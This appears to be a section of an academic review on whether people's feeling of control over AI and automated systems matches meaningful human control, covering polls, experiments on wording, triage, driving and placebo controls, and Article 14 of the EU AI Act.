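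Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about collective control directly. One statement was that if AI systems advance far enough, people "may no longer be able to turn them off", and participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale. This is a much better question, although "may" makes the statement easy to agree with. Someone could reasonably agree whether they thought the chance was one in a hundred or nine in ten. Hou and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform to test the effects of language, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such fears are among the public.

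The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. It was 52% in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. Between 2024 and 2025, that share hardly changed, while the share wanting more personal control grew by six points, so asking about concern is a poor substitute for asking about control.

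Pew ran that survey from June 22 to 28, 2026, just before the first of a series of security incidents involving AI agents became public in July. It therefore provides a baseline for concern, and the healthcare questions from the same week provide one for exposure control. To measure a change in collective control, pollsters would also need earlier answers to a question like the one about turning AI off, since concern could rise because people had become more afraid of losing control or only because they trusted the companies less.

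### What the machine is called

The name for a machine can affect how controllable it sounds, even when people know nothing else about it. In their first study, Langer and colleagues gave each participant one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". Participants then rated statements about what the term referred to on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the statements measured controllability, including the statement that it "is controllable by humans".

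Langer and colleagues found that participants rated a "computer", a "computer program" and a "robot" as more controllable than "artificial intelligence", but reported no such difference for "algorithm". The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in ratings of controllability. It explained more of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed (44%) and in whether people could picture it (36%).

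Participants saw robots as more controllable than AI. This is surprising because Langer and colleagues had suggested that robots might seem less controllable than computers, since people imagine them acting autonomously. They might have expected the same in a comparison with AI. Familiarity cannot explain the result, since participants found robots less familiar than AI, but they did find robots easier to picture. Robots may have seemed more manageable because a body can have a stop button and can be in only one room at a time. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not obviously extend to computer programs.

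If the finding holds for polls, asking about "computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence" would produce more confident answers about control. Pew made a similar change to its question about concern, which referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" in November 2021 and "artificial intelligence (AI)" from December 2022. The share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37% before the change and 38% after it, so the new wording seems to have made little difference, unless something else in those 13 months offset its effect. But both versions included "artificial intelligence", and wording may affect answers about concern differently from answers about control.

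The experiment, which Langer and colleagues published in April 2022, also predates ChatGPT. Many people have since used something called AI every day, and for them the term may now suggest a text box rather than an autonomous mind. This could have made AI sound more controllable, or less so if their chatbots often ignored instructions. Researchers would have to repeat the study to find out.

### Humanlike descriptions and fear of losing control

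A writer can also make a machine sound more or less like a person without changing its name. Hou and colleagues tested whether this affects fear of losing control. Between January and May 2026, US participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. The articles were about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. Each set came in two versions. One stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers excluded people who had done badly on a reading test, 718 participants remained across the four combinations of topic and wording.

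Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the answers about language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that humanlike language had no effect on fear of losing control. The same was true for recommendation systems alone, but the evidence for language models alone was inconclusive. This exception is important because people are more likely to worry about losing control of a chatbot's successors than of a program that suggests films.

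Both versions of the text included the statement that nobody fully understands large language models, so any worry this caused would have affected both groups equally. The experiment therefore tested the effect of describing the same facts in more human terms, and only in a single reading session. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over a longer period might have a larger effect.

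A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. Such a change was hard to detect because participants rated different statements about control before and after reading. If people tend to agree more readily with one set of statements, their average would shift whatever they had read. This problem does not affect the comparison between humanlike and plain language, since all the groups rated the same statements in the same order.

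### Calling an assistant autonomous or sentient

Pauketat and colleagues changed the facts about the machine as well as the language. Across four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant". In the first experiment, some read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act independently. In their version, a cool breeze came into the room one day, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

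Participants rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average and the other version's at 12, so the description worked as intended. Those who read about the autonomous version rated AI in general about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale, but they were not significantly more likely to support bans on advanced AI. In the second experiment, the assistant was described as having both feelings and senses or neither. Sentience raised perceived harm by a similar amount and increased support for bans. Across all four experiments, however, autonomy had a more consistent effect than sentience on how threatening AI seemed.

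People also inferred autonomy from sentience, and sentience from autonomy. They rated a sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than one without feelings, and an autonomous Corion about 30 points more sentient than one that was not autonomous. So if a manufacturer advertised Ruth's robot as sensitive to her moods, she might conclude that it also had its own goals.

The measures described for the first two experiments do not include perceived control, so they cannot confirm the natural assumption that Ruth would then feel less able to control the robot. Participants rated how far Corion could "control themselves", not how far anybody else could control Corion. Both could be high, as with a disciplined employee who follows instructions. Perceived harm is not a substitute for perceived control either, because Ruth could feel threatened by an obedient robot if she thought a thief might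 get the remote.

The story may even have reassured people about control, because an assistant that could wake itself up and choose its own reading still had to take orders. After reading about Corion's abilities, participants in every group learned that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime.

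## Does feeling in control match meaningful human control?

If feeling in control were a reliable sign of meaningful human control, a regulator could check a hospital's triage system by asking the nurses whether they felt in control of it. The regulator might assume that perceived control is necessary for meaningful human control, so that a nurse's feeling powerless would prove such control was missing. Or the regulator might assume that perceived control is sufficient, so that a nurse's feeling in control would prove it was present.

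### Is perceived control necessary?

The case for necessity starts from tracing, the condition that a system's conduct leads back to someone who understands it and their own responsibility.

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if at least one person accepts that they answer for what it does.
2. People accept that they answer for a system only if they believe they can influence it.
3. Therefore, a system is under meaningful human control only if at least one person believes they can influence it.

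Suppose Ruth's physician sets the limits on Ruth's doses and accepts responsibility for them. The robot applies every change she makes within a minute, and she could confirm this in its log at any time. But a faulty screen at the clinic makes it look as though the robot ignores half of her changes, so she believes she has very little influence over it. The robot still responds to her medical reasons, and she is in a position to understand what it does, which is all that tracing requires. Both conditions for meaningful human control therefore hold, although nobody feels in control.

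The counterexample works because people can accept responsibility for things they think they cannot influence. The arrangement may be fragile, however. A physician who thinks her changes have no effect may stop making them, or enter each one twice, and the robot would then no longer give the doses she thinks right. But this supports only the weaker claim that perceived control helps meaningful human control last. A nurse's feeling of powerlessness is therefore a reason to inspect the triage system, but the system may be working as it should.

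### Is perceived control sufficient?

The argument for sufficiency needs more premises because it has to establish both tracing and tracking, the condition that a system responds to the relevant human reasons.

1. People feel in control of a system only when what it does matches what they intend.
2. A system that does what someone intends is tracking the relevant reasons.
3. People who feel in control of a system accept responsibility for it, so its conduct can be traced to them.
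4. A system that satisfies tracking and tracing is under meaningful human control.
5. Therefore, a system that someone feels in control of is under meaningful human control.

Suppose the rental company fits Ruth's robot with a dial marked "caution" that is connected to nothing. Ruth turns it up to nine, and the robot keeps well clear of her feet, as it always has. She feels in control of how it moves and would accept the blame if it hit a visitor. But the robot would have moved the same way if she had turned the dial to one, so it is not tracking her wish for caution. She does not satisfy the tracing condition either, because she misunderstands the machine she accepts responsibility for.

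Even if the dial worked, the argument would still fail, because the reasons that matter may not be the user's. If the robot brought Ruth a third painkiller whenever she asked, it would do exactly what she intended but ignore her physician's reasons for the limit.

### The sense of agency as evidence

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Radboud University), Tiebosch (2024) defends a different connection between feeling in control and meaningful human control. A machine can meet the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to people's reasons, while nobody is operating it. This implies that a machine can gain autonomy without people losing control, which critics of meaningful human control deny. Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports this idea empirically, because people's experience of control also seems to depend more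 on their intentions than on direct operation.

The main evidence comes from experiments in which a program helps people by overriding their input. In one from 2015, participants used a keyboard to move a dot on a screen, and the program discarded many of their commands to improve the result. They generally felt more agency with this help than without it. A 2017 experiment found a similar effect even though participants knew about the assistance, so they had not simply mistaken the program's work for their own.

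Tiebosch explains these results with a scale of reasons that the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed in 2019. Some reasons are proximal, or close to the behaviour they produce, such as wanting to lock a door. Others are distal, such as wanting not to be burgled. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. A program that ignores a clumsy keystroke to put the dot where the user wants it follows this rule. If users then feel more agency, their experience is consistent with the theory.

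The joystick experiment by Ueda and colleagues is one of Tiebosch's examples, but it also creates a difficulty. At full automation, the cursor did exactly what participants intended, yet they felt less in control than when they steered unaided. Evidently, people don't feel fully in control just because the outcome matches their intention. They also notice whether their own movements make a difference.

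Tiebosch offers separate explanations for other results that seem to contradict the thesis. Operators of construction machinery felt much less agency when automation pursued the goal for them than when it helped them along a path. Tiebosch suggests that they had their own, equally good ideas about how to reach the goal. In a driving experiment, automated steering reduced the sense of agency, but one participant without a driving licence reported an increase. Tiebosch takes this as a sign that experienced drivers had more detailed intentions, which the automation could interfere with. Both explanations are plausible, but one person's answer is very little evidence. Researchers also risk treating every rise in agency as a sign that the machine matched people's intentions, and every fall as a sign that it did not. They could avoid this by asking people how they want to do a task before the machine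 starts helping.

The best-known result on the other side is Berberian and colleagues' simulated flight, in which participants' sense of agency fell with each step of automation. Tiebosch replies that the automation in the study took over participants' decisions, and that letting them approve, reject or modify a suggested heading might have preserved their sense of agency. But most conditions already let participants withhold a heading, and their sense of agency still fell. Being able to modify a heading might have prevented this.

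Even if matching intentions fully explained the sense of agency, this would not confirm the tracking condition, which concerns what keeps people responsible. People might feel in control when it would be unfair to blame them. The experiments are better evidence that a machine can take over much of a task without making people feel powerless.

The same research also shows that designers can create a feeling of control artificially. In a virtual-reality experiment that Tiebosch cites, participants felt more agency over the object they were moving when the display halved the visible error in their movements, even though it misrepresented where their hands were. Tiebosch counts this as support, since the picture matched what people intended. But Tiebosch also proposes using measures such as intentional binding to evaluate meaningful human control, and any measure that tracks the sense of agency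 could score a misleading display higher than an accurate one.

Tiebosch also holds that people must perceive their control as significant, partly because those with a weak sense of agency tend to disown what a system does. This is a good reason to care whether people feel in control. But like the objection about the physician, it concerns what makes control last, and does not show that having control requires feeling in control.

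### Triage with an AI partner

Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to measure subjective, normative and moral control in one experiment. They ran it in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for people with COVID-19. The 21 participants were aged 19 to 47 and had no medical background. Each played a physician and assigned simulated patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home. Each round had 16 patients but only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds.

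Participants did one round alone and then one with each of three team designs, in random order.

- *Advice.* An AI agent supplied statistics about earlier patients and recommended a decision, which the participant could follow or ignore.
- *Divided work.* The participant assigned some patients to the agent, which returned cases that it scored too closely to separate.
- *Prior instruction.* The agent triaged every patient itself, using the guidelines and the values that the participant had stated beforehand.

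| Component | What the researchers recorded | Result across the four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Ratings of four statements about overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions | No significant difference (χ² = 6.17) |
| Subjective control | Contentment with four decisions picked at random | Average of 3.1, no significant difference (χ² = 3.74) |
| Normative control | Share of decisions that a medical expert considered compliant with the guidelines | 54% overall, highest with divided work and lowest when working alone (F = 18.79) |
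| Moral control | A score of +1, 0 or −1 for each decision's fit with the participant's stated values | Averages between −0.22 and 0.12, not significantly different from zero |

According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work, but their own ratings of control do not support this. Their experience of the task did differ significantly. When the agent decided everything, they felt less moral strain, liked the task less and found the collaboration less believable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in felt control.

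The four statements were a poor test of perceived control. One was "I felt time pressure when making my choices." None mentioned the agent or whether the participant could have changed what it did. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge this problem with one statement, since a participant could feel no control over the agent's decisions and still think care was well distributed.

Compliance with the guidelines was better in the designs with advice or divided work than in the one with prior instruction, which was not significantly better than working alone. The researchers attribute the poor result for prior instruction to the participant's lack of influence during triage. But they warn that compliance is only weak evidence of control.

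The round without AI is another reason for caution. Participants who worked alone made every decision themselves, so no machine could have taken control from them, yet they complied least. The agent's help may have improved decisions without giving anyone more control.

People can also use their control to break a guideline for a good reason. The guidelines assigned a severely ill but fairly fit patient to intensive care, but a participant might send that patient to a ward to keep a bed free for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that many participants planned ahead in this way, although their data cannot confirm it. The expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience, judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free and so would have counted this as a violation, which means that a program applying the guidelines mechanically could score higher than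 a thoughtful physician with full control.

Van den Bosch and colleagues still regard systematic, sustained compliance as a sign of normative control, especially if other evidence, such as people's explanations of their decisions, supports it. The most useful further test would be to change the guidelines halfway through and see whether the physician could make the team follow the new ones.

The researchers admit that their measure of moral control failed. They blame their questions about values, which asked whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should matter when beds were scarce. Such questions may not make people think very deeply. The scoring may be equally at fault. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one to intensive care scored +1 and sending one home scored −1, apparently regardless of how ill the patient was. Someone who wanted marital status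 to decide only between equally ill patients would lose a point for sending home a married patient with mild symptoms.

### Drivers and a car that steers towards a motorcyclist

George and colleagues compared people's ratings with their behaviour more directly. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a two-lane road, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers had a steering wheel but no working pedals. In every automated trial, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene.

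Each driver completed four trials in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel and correct what the automation was doing. In traded control, only one of them had control at a time. The driver took control by turning the wheel with enough force, and the automation gradually regained it once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

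After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five, which the researchers had derived from the four properties, were about control, responsibility, mutual understanding and working together. The other two were about safety and trust. The moral operational design domain had no statement because it was the same in both modes.

They also recorded the drivers' behavior, including how quickly drivers reacted to the failure, how hard they turned the wheel, how strongly they and the automation pushed against each other, how often they took over and how close they came to hitting the motorcyclist.

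When George and colleagues compared the two modes, drivers' ratings mostly matched their behaviour. With shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force, took over more often and left more time before a possible collision. They also gave shared control higher ratings for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it, although the researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory. Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between them.

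The agreement largely disappeared across individual trials, where only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour held.

| Rating | Behaviour | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car understood my intentions | Conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering | More conflict, lower rating | As predicted (β = −0.34, p = 0.001) |
| Sufficient control | Reaction time to the failure | Slower reaction, lower rating | Opposite direction (β = 0.24, p = 0.014) |
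| Sufficient control | Time left before a possible collision | More time, higher rating | No significant link |
| Responsible | Number of takeovers | More takeovers, higher rating | No significant link |

The link with reaction time is the most troubling, since drivers who felt more in control had taken longer to save the motorcyclist. George and colleagues doubt that confidence made people complacent, because drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster with shared control. But that comparison doesn't rule out complacency. The analysis allowed for the difference between modes, so confident drivers could still have been slower than less confident drivers using the same mode. The researchers also suggest that drivers who reacted late felt more in control because they had to make a bigger correction, which people notice more.

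This result is only a lead for further research. If no real links existed, the chance of at least one false positive in 15 independent tests at the usual threshold would be about 54%. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but the one with reaction time does not. A larger experiment might also find links that this one, with only 24 drivers, did not.

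The confirmed link involves drivers' feeling that the car understood them, but the car followed a prerecorded path that did not adapt to them. They probably felt understood because the wheel resisted little when they wanted to turn it. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning could make people feel understood by such a car. A manufacturer could therefore raise its score on a question about the second property, mutually compatible representations, without giving the car any representation of its driver.

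Ratings of sufficient control have a similar limitation. Nobody in the experiment could brake. One driver said that being unable to influence the speed made them feel less in control, but others may have judged only the steering. George and colleagues say that perceived meaningful human control does not show that its conditions hold, since people may feel in control when they have little ability or authority to affect the outcome.

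### Controls that do nothing, and controls that do a little

Ruth's disconnected dial has real counterparts. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) mention pedestrian-crossing buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts that have no effect. They also describe a Facebook setting that let people restrict their data to "Friends Only", though the company still shared it with outside apps their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

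The best-known experiment on such controls is *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues. They gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had the slider, even if it only put the posts in random order. Participants also found ways to explain how unexpected posts fitted the setting they had chosen.

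Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test in 2023 with 762 adults from a random sample of the US population. Some had no slider, some had a working slider and some had one that did nothing. The non-working slider increased satisfaction only slightly, much less than in the original study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found a small effect.

The newer experiment also tested four explanations for why people might be satisfied: they expect a slider to work, they enjoy clicking itself, they like having a control available, or a random order brings up more interesting posts. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, as would be expected if it came from their expectations. Displaying a control that people don't use may therefore achieve little. However, satisfaction with a feed differs from perceived control over it, since a person can enjoy posts they had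 no part in choosing.

A much larger set of experiments casts doubt on the related idea that having a choice creates an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted, unless choosing did make it more likely. This weakens the usual interpretation of Langer's lottery experiment. Office workers might have wanted more money for a ticket they had chosen without believing it was more likely to win.

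The newer results cast doubt on whether designers can easily create a strong feeling of control with a button that does nothing. Perceived control is still not sufficient for meaningful human control, because one person who feels in control while turning a dial that does nothing is a counterexample. The results are more relevant to how often a regulator would be misled by asking people whether they feel in control.

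A control that has a small effect may be more persuasive than one that has none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to use algorithms they know are imperfect, even when the algorithms forecast better than people do. In their first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

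One group of participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it however they wished. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result.

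In the second experiment, how much people could adjust the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more control. In the third, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model forecast better than they did.

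These participants had some control, because their adjustments changed the forecasts, but their willingness to use the model was a poor guide to how much. If the model placed a student at the 30th percentile and a participant was sure that the 70th was right, an adjustment of 10 would only move the forecast to the 40th. An employer could similarly get recruiters to accept a hiring program by letting them move each applicant up or down one place, while the program still decided who was near the top.

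Dietvorst and colleagues also found that limiting people's adjustments made forecasts more accurate in the long run, because people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they change them. But a restriction that improves accuracy may still be incompatible with meaningful human control. A limit of 10 percentiles might stop a teacher from spoiling good forecasts, but it would also stop her from correcting one she knew was badly wrong because the student had been ill. The experiments used a statistical formula that made one forecast at a time, so people may react differently when they can make small adjustments to a machine that acts by itself.

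### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants or triage emergency patients. Article 14 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

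- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt

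This list covers most of the epistemic and embodied dimensions of control, but it does not require the machine to act according to the overseer's values. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and triage, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 14 would not apply directly to a car like the one in George and colleagues' simulator, because the Act leaves cars to separate EU vehicle-approval rules.

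A survey of overseers' confidence would not show that a system complied. Suppose all 50 nurses in a hospital say they could override its triage program. The override button might record their objection without changing which bed the patient gets, and, as with Ruth's dead microphone, it might be a long time before anyone noticed. If the button worked but the nurses doubted it, the design could still meet the requirement for an override, though their doubts might show that they hadn't been trained properly.

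The clause on automation bias makes confidence even harder to interpret. Nurses who rely too much on the program may feel especially sure that they understand it, so very high average confidence could be a sign of the bias that the clause is meant to prevent.

An inspector could learn more by inserting errors into a simulated shift. The inspector would count how many errors the nurses noticed and how often they overrode the program in time, and would record whether each override changed what happened to the patient. If the nurses also rated their confidence before the shift, the inspector could identify those who were sure they could stop a bad decision but then failed to.
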